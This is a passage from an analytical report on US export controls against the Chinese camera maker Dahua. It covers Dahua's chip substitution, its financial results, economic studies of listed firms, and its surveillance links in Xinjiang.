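
None of these chips is known to use only Chinese tools.

### Replacing Nvidia in servers and training

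It is unclear what Dahua now uses in place of Nvidia's GPUs. The company needs chips both to run recognition software for customers, which its servers did with the Nvidia P4, and to train that software.

Before the listing, Huawei already had a credible replacement, on paper, for the Nvidia P4 in running recognition networks. Its Ascend 310 performs up to 16 trillion integer operations a second, against 22 trillion for the P4, and Huawei sold a card with four of them. But Dahua would have had to convert its networks to Huawei's software and check that they were still as fast and accurate. TSMC also made the Ascend chips, so the 2020 rules cut off their production at the same time as that of HiSilicon's camera chips.

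Dahua could also need fewer server GPUs if cameras and recorders did more of the recognition themselves. SigmaStar is still developing a recorder SoC that can decode 32 streams of high-definition video, perform about 4 trillion AI operations a second and support searching images by text description. Dahua's smaller face recognition server took in about as many streams, but the SoC has less than a fifth of the P4's computing power. Decoding a stream is much easier than recognising everyone in it, so a recorder with this chip could do some of a small server's work, but not search millions of faces across a city.

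Training AI models is harder to move to Chinese chips than running them, because it takes much more computing power and researchers' tools are often built around Nvidia's software. Huawei's larger Ascend chips are the obvious Chinese candidate, but there is no good evidence that Dahua trains on them. It may equally have kept using GPUs it bought before the rules tightened. The evidence that Dahua successfully switched is therefore weakest for server chips, which also had the fewest good replacements to begin with.

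### The price of choosing HiSilicon

Chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon are a serious commercial drawback for most camera makers because Section 889, a 2018 US procurement law, bars federal agencies from buying equipment that uses Huawei technology as a substantial or essential component. A camera's SoC very likely qualifies as one. Dropping HiSilicon in 2019 made sense for Hanwha, which wanted American customers.

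The drawback now extends to sales outside government. The FCC has to authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States, and a new rule allows it to refuse a device of any brand because of a chip inside. The dashboard camera and video transmitter were the first two products the FCC banned under this rule, according to Tom's Hardware.

Dahua has much less to lose, because the United States already restricts its products by name. Section 889 covers Dahua's cameras whichever chips they contain. The FCC also includes Dahua on its Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable national security risk. The 129 companies Dahua reported include a Canadian subsidiary but none identified as American.

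The choice of chip could still matter in some cases. The FCC lists Dahua's video equipment only to the extent that it is for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other national security purposes, while Huawei's entry has no such limit. A Dahua product for other uses might in principle still get authorisation, but probably not if it contains a HiSilicon chip. The chip-level rule also makes it harder to sell Dahua-made cameras in the United States under another company's name if they contain HiSilicon chips.

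Otherwise, the American bans give Dahua little reason to avoid HiSilicon's chips. A camera maker with a large American business has to weigh the benefits of a good Chinese chip against the American sales it would lose, but Dahua has already lost most of its own.

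## How to judge whether the controls worked

Whether the controls worked depends on what they were meant to achieve, and the US government never set a measurable target. Seven years after the listing, Dahua still sells cameras around the world and has found other sources for many of its chips, but that alone doesn't show that the controls failed.

### Five meanings of "working"

The 2019 rule gives a reason for listing Dahua but no clear goal. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross came closer to stating one when he said the action would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Security industry reels from blacklisting of Hikvision, Dahua*, 2019). Read literally, this goal concerns where American technology goes. Ross did not promise that Dahua would shrink or that the repression would ease.

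People who disagree about whether the controls worked may simply have different results in mind. There are at least five.

| Meaning | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Denial: Dahua cannot get the chips | Products withdrawn or orders unfilled for lack of a chip |
| Delay: Dahua gets them later | New products arriving later than those of unlisted rivals |
| Cost: Dahua pays more | Dearer parts, larger stocks, engineers busy with redesigns |
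| Conduct: Dahua changes what it does in Xinjiang | Contracts ended or ethnic recognition removed, with no likelier cause |
| Non-participation: American companies stop contributing | An end to their shipments, wherever they make the goods |

A control can achieve one of these without the others. If every American supplier stopped selling to Dahua and Dahua continued its business using Chinese chips, the control would have achieved what Ross described without denying Dahua anything.

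Dahua's accounts are the easiest evidence to get, but they are relevant only to denial, delay and cost, and only indirectly. Revenue can fall because a company cannot get chips or because its customers have run out of money.

### Forecasts and results

Saleem's *U.S. Ups the Ante in the Ongoing Trade War* reports that John Honovich of IPVM expected a "devastating" impact on Dahua and Hikvision because they relied heavily on American parts. Surfaro forecast a "moderate to high" impact on the industry. He also quoted Isaac Stone Fish of the Asia Society, who thought the damage to reputations would outweigh the financial costs. Danielle VanZandt, an analyst at Frost & Sullivan, told SecurityInfoWatch that the two companies had not lost many customers because of the 2018 ban on federal purchases, and that the effect of the listing was not yet clear.

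| Year | Revenue (RMB billion) | Net profit (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23.67 | 2.53 |
| 2019 | 26.15 | 3.19 |
| 2020 | 26.47 | 3.90 |
| 2021 | 32.84 | 2.40 (to September) |
| 2022 | 30.57 | 1.69 (to September) |
| 2023 | 32.22 | 7.36 |
| 2024 | 32.18 | 2.91 |
| 2025 | 32.74 | 3.86 |
| 2026 (to September) | 25.11 | 2.90 |

The figures to 2020 come from Dahua's *2020 Annual Report* (2021), and revenue for 2021 to 2025 comes from Stock Analysis' *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Income Statement* (2026). The part-year profits for 2021 and 2022 are based on Dahua's *2022年第三季度报告* (2022), and the 2026 figures are from Dahua's *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026). The 2025 profit is from Guo, Huan and Yuan's broker's note, *26Q1 收入、利润实现高质量开局* (2026). Profits for 2023 and 2024 are worked back from the growth rates in that note and in Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings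 summary*.

Dahua's revenue has been higher than in 2019 in every full year since the listing, so Honovich was wrong about the scale of the damage, at least to sales. But Dahua could still have lost a good deal of growth. Its revenue rose 25 percent between 2019 and 2025, about as much as it had risen in 2018 alone. Some of this slowdown came too early to blame on the listing, because growth had already fallen to about 10 percent in 2019 and the listing covered less than three months of that year.

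Net profit is a worse guide than revenue because one-off gains distort it. Dahua's net profit rose 22 percent in 2020, but without one-off items it fell 9 percent, to RMB 2.74 billion. Dahua made RMB 1.14 billion from disposing of assets that year. About RMB 1 billion of its one-off gains came in the third quarter, when it signed the formal agreement to sell its chip design subsidiary, Huatu Weixin, so the sale probably accounts for most of the gain. If so, Dahua's profit rose in the first full year after the listing only because of that sale. The 2023 profit almost certainly includes an even larger one-off gain, since revenue grew only 5 percent.

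Inventories are a more direct sign of worry about supply. Dahua's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) puts them at RMB 10.73 billion at the end of September 2026, up 76 percent from RMB 6.09 billion nine months earlier. Advance payments for purchases more than doubled. Dahua attributes the rise in inventories to stockpiling but does not say why it stockpiled. The 2026 shortage of memory and camera chips gave any camera maker reason to stock up. Dahua may also have been preparing for November, when the suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries was due to return. Its operations used RMB 2.17 billion in cash over the nine months, so stockpiling on this scale is costly, but we can't tell how much of that cost US controls caused.

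Dahua's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, shows little sign of higher costs. Quartr gives a margin of 40.6 percent for 2025, up 1.8 points from 2024. Dahua may have passed higher costs on to customers or sold more software, so the margin is only modest evidence that costs did not rise. The fall in net profit in the third quarter of 2026 also had other causes. CFi.CN's *大华股份AI业务高增115% 调价落地盈利将修复* (2026) lists losses on financial investments, a stronger yuan and old orders taken at low prices.

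The best evidence of delay concerns chips for large AI models. Dahua's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026) describes production capacity for high-end chips as constrained, and says the chips its industry uses to run AI models are struggling to keep up with the models. Dahua redesigned a vision model to suit the chips it could get, and says this raised the use of their computing power by 30 percent. It also wrote software to run its models on Chinese chips and built training clusters that support Chinese hardware, though it does not name the chips.

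This work takes engineers' time that Dahua could have spent on something else. But the shortage probably comes more from the China-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment than from Dahua's own listing. Dahua's revenue from products related to large models has also grown despite the shortage, rising 115 percent to RMB 1.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CFi.CN.

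### Other explanations for the slowdown

Several other things happened to Dahua in the same years. The ban on federal purchases took effect in August 2019, two months before the listing. The pandemic followed, then the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. In 2022 the FCC banned new models of Dahua's equipment for security uses, and in June 2026 it extended the ban to older models, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026).

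The American bans probably explain little of the slowdown in total revenue. An industry association head quoted in China Daily's *US curbs have limited impact on tech firms* (2026) said the affected companies now did very little business in the United States. *China Daily* is a state newspaper with an interest in playing down the harm, but the claim is plausible for Dahua, which has much larger markets elsewhere.

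Chinese local governments probably matter more. They buy many of the city surveillance systems that Dahua sells, and Dahua warned in its 2020 annual report that their debts could slow demand and delay payments. Lower demand would reduce Dahua's sales regardless of which chips its cameras contain. Weak demand in China was also holding back Hikvision's recovery, according to Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, which notes that Hikvision earns over 60 percent of its revenue there.

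Government support could also hide some of the damage. Dahua's one-off subsidies rose from RMB 78 million in 2018 to RMB 208 million in 2020. That is too little to hide a collapse, although these figures leave out subsidies tied to its regular business.

In its worst quarter, July to September 2022, Dahua's revenue fell 11 percent and its net profit 77 percent from a year earlier. The much tighter US rule did not take effect for Dahua until October 21, so it can hardly have caused the slump. China's pandemic restrictions and strained local budgets are more likely causes. Revenue rose in 2023, the first full year under the tighter rule, and the end of the pandemic restrictions may explain some of that recovery.

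Comparing Dahua with Hikvision is of limited help because BIS listed both on the same day. Hikvision reported revenue of about RMB 50 billion for 2018. Security World Market's *Hikvision releases 2025 full year and 2026 Q1 financial results* reports that the company spent RMB 11.75 billion, or 12.7 percent of revenue, on research and development in 2025, which implies revenue of about RMB 92.5 billion. Hikvision's revenue therefore grew by about 85 percent, while Dahua's grew by 38 percent. This shows that a large camera maker could grow a lot under the 2019 listing, but it doesn't show how much faster either company would have grown without it.

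The comparison is more useful from October 2022, when BIS tightened the rule for Dahua but not for Hikvision. Hikvision's revenue grew by roughly 11 percent over the next three years, from about RMB 83 billion in 2022, while Dahua's grew by 7 percent. We would expect a gap in this direction if the tighter rule hurt Dahua, but the gap is small. Dahua also sold subsidiaries in 2025, which lowered its revenue for reasons unrelated to chips. The tighter rule may have had a small effect on Dahua's sales, but probably not a large one.

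Uniview, another Hangzhou camera maker, would be a better comparison for the original listing. BIS did not list it until December 2024, so for five years Uniview faced the same Chinese economy and chip shortage as Dahua without needing licences for American goods. If the listing badly hurt Dahua, Uniview should have gained ground on it. It is unclear whether it did, and comparing their sales would probably overstate the harm, because a customer who switched from Dahua to Uniview would lower one company's sales and raise the other's.

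### Studies of listed companies

Economists have tried to solve this problem by comparing many companies on the Entity List with similar companies that are not on it. The most relevant study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), from the US research organisation MITRE, uses data from 2012 to 2024 on 149 Chinese companies on the list. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how each group of companies changed after being listed with how similar companies not yet on the list changed over the same period. This method measures the effect of listing only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without it.

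In one study, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent on average, total assets by 36 percent and the number of employees by 33 percent. It had no statistically significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts, so the companies in the study did not look much closer to bankruptcy.

The 58 percent figure almost certainly does not apply to Dahua. Its revenue averaged about RMB 31 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. If the listing had reduced revenue by 58 percent, Dahua would have averaged about RMB 73 billion without it, nearly three times its 2019 revenue. That is hard to believe for a company whose growth had already slowed to 10 percent. Dahua was also much larger than most companies in the study. The average company had revenue of about RMB 700 million before it was listed, and Dahua's was 37 times as large. A big company can hold more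 inventory, pay engineers to redesign its products and persuade suppliers to work harder to fill its orders.

The study is also limited to companies with at least three years of data after listing, so it leaves out any that quickly failed. It does not show why revenue fell either. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed companies may have made worse products or been unable to fill orders, or that customers may have avoided them as risky. The last possibility is close to what Stone Fish predicted in 2019, and it would mean that a listing can hurt a company without blocking any of its chip supply.

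A New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues also looked at the American suppliers. According to a summary by Albertson and colleagues, these suppliers lost market value, profits and jobs, while Chinese companies replaced them with new ones in China and other countries. This fits Dahua's camera chips quite well. It does not necessarily contradict the MITRE study, since a company can replace a supplier and still end up with more expensive or worse parts.

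*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with military uses, comparing goods under the rule with goods that narrowly escaped it. Affected Chinese companies sharply cut their imports of the restricted goods, raised research spending by 49 percent and filed 41 percent more patents. The study is not about the Entity List, and a patent does not show that a company can make a working chip. Still, the study is good evidence that companies respond to export controls by trying to invent alternatives to the restricted goods.

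### Do controls speed up substitution?

Some critics argue that export controls defeat themselves. They say that controls lead Chinese buyers to want Chinese chips, that Chinese companies can supply them, and that without the controls this shift would have happened much later, if at all. In their view, the United States then loses both the sales and its power to cut off supply.

Controls plausibly make buyers want Chinese chips. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Chinese companies switching to domestic chips as a hedge against future controls, but also because of pressure from the Chinese government and the chips' improving quality. Dahua was hedging by 2020, when its annual report described backup plans and a wider range of suppliers. But it had probably bought most of its camera chips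 from HiSilicon before the listing, so American suppliers had less business to lose than this argument implies. Controls can also push a Chinese buyer towards an American supplier, at least for a while, as Dahua's 2020 orders from Ambarella showed.

The claim that China would otherwise have stayed dependent is much weaker. China's programme to build up its chip industry began in 2014, five years before the listing, and commits well over $150 billion through 2030, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to electric cars and solar panels, where Chinese companies came to lead without similar American export controls. The critics' argument is strongest as a claim about speed. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* accepts that China had long wanted to depend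 less on American technology, but argues that controls significantly accelerated the effort and won over Chinese companies that had been less committed to it. This seems right, though nobody knows how many years the controls saved China.

A widely reported 2026 count by Morgan Stanley does not settle whether the controls worked. The bank looked at 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. About one in five of those that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. The increase is real, but the count has no comparison group and starts after years of controls and state funding, so it cannot show that US controls caused the change, despite TechRadar's headline. A company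 can also go public without having removed a supply bottleneck.

Chinese companies can supply replacements for some chips more easily than others. According to CSIS, China now has about half of the world's capacity for the older production processes that camera SoCs can use. Advanced GPUs are much harder to replace, although Chinese suppliers are gaining market share, and CSIS cites a forecast that they would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But suppliers can have a large market share and still not make enough good chips, as Dahua's complaint about high-end capacity suggests. We can therefore infer little from Dahua's experience with cameras about how quickly a company could replace the GPUs it needs to train large models.

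Supporters of controls also object that a rule with gaps is a poor test of whether a tighter rule would work. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, argues that they work when they close the right chokepoints, and that the aim is to raise China's costs and slow it down. The 2019 rule did not close those chokepoints for Dahua, since it did not restrict most chips made outside the United States.

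Gaps in export controls matter beyond Dahua too. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that after the United States alone restricted sales to China, American chip exports fell, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment.

This is a good objection to using the 2019 listing as proof that controls fail. It is weaker for the years after October 2022, when Dahua faced a much tighter rule and its revenue still grew slightly. But by then Dahua had had three years to prepare. An equally tight rule in 2019, before other Chinese suppliers had grown large, might have hurt it far more.

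### Xinjiang and the case for refusing to supply

The financial evidence doesn't show whether Dahua changed its conduct. Setiwaldi's 2023 briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, collects findings from before and after the listing. In 2017 Dahua disclosed a ten-year surveillance contract worth more than RMB 4.3 billion in Yarkand, in southern Xinjiang. IPVM later found Dahua documents from 2019 and 2020 referring to software for sending "real-time Uyghur warnings". In November 2020 a Dahua software kit for developers still contained code for tracking Uyghurs by their faces. Dahua removed it after IPVM pointed it out.

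In October 2022 IPVM found four camera models on Dahua's website whose recognition attributes included race, skin colour and "Xinjiang/Tibet". Dahua said the information was outdated. Its 2021 annual report listed five subsidiaries in the region. Dahua denies ever developing products aimed at an ethnic group, but it has confirmed that it sells skin colour analytics and has defended them as a basic feature.

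The listing evidently did not change Dahua's conduct quickly. The clearest improvement, the removal of the code, followed public exposure and had no obvious connection with chips. Dahua may have pulled back from Xinjiang after 2022, but to credit the controls with that, we would need to rule out other causes, such as bad publicity, finished projects or local governments with less to spend.

There is still a good case for the listing even if Dahua never changes. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer plans to hurt someone with a tool should refuse to sell it, even if the shop next door will. The other shop's willingness to sell affects how much good the refusal does, but it does not make the sale acceptable. Setiwaldi recommends banning exports of surveillance components, and Ross's statement makes most sense as an argument of this kind.

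One objection is that refusing to supply Dahua costs American companies money. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* quotes the New York Fed study's finding that controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the technology. These costs matter a great deal if the aim is to keep America ahead in chips, but less if it is to avoid taking part in serious abuses, because a business has a weak claim to profits from such abuses.

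A hard drive or an ordinary camera chip contributes much less to repression than software that picks out Uyghurs, and that might justify treating the products differently. But a police surveillance system cannot work without cameras and storage for the footage, and the suppliers knew who their customer was.

The standard for a control is also lower under the case for refusal, because American companies only have to stop supplying Dahua. The 2019 rule did not meet even this standard for much of the trade we can trace, including Ambarella's chips and the American hard drives.
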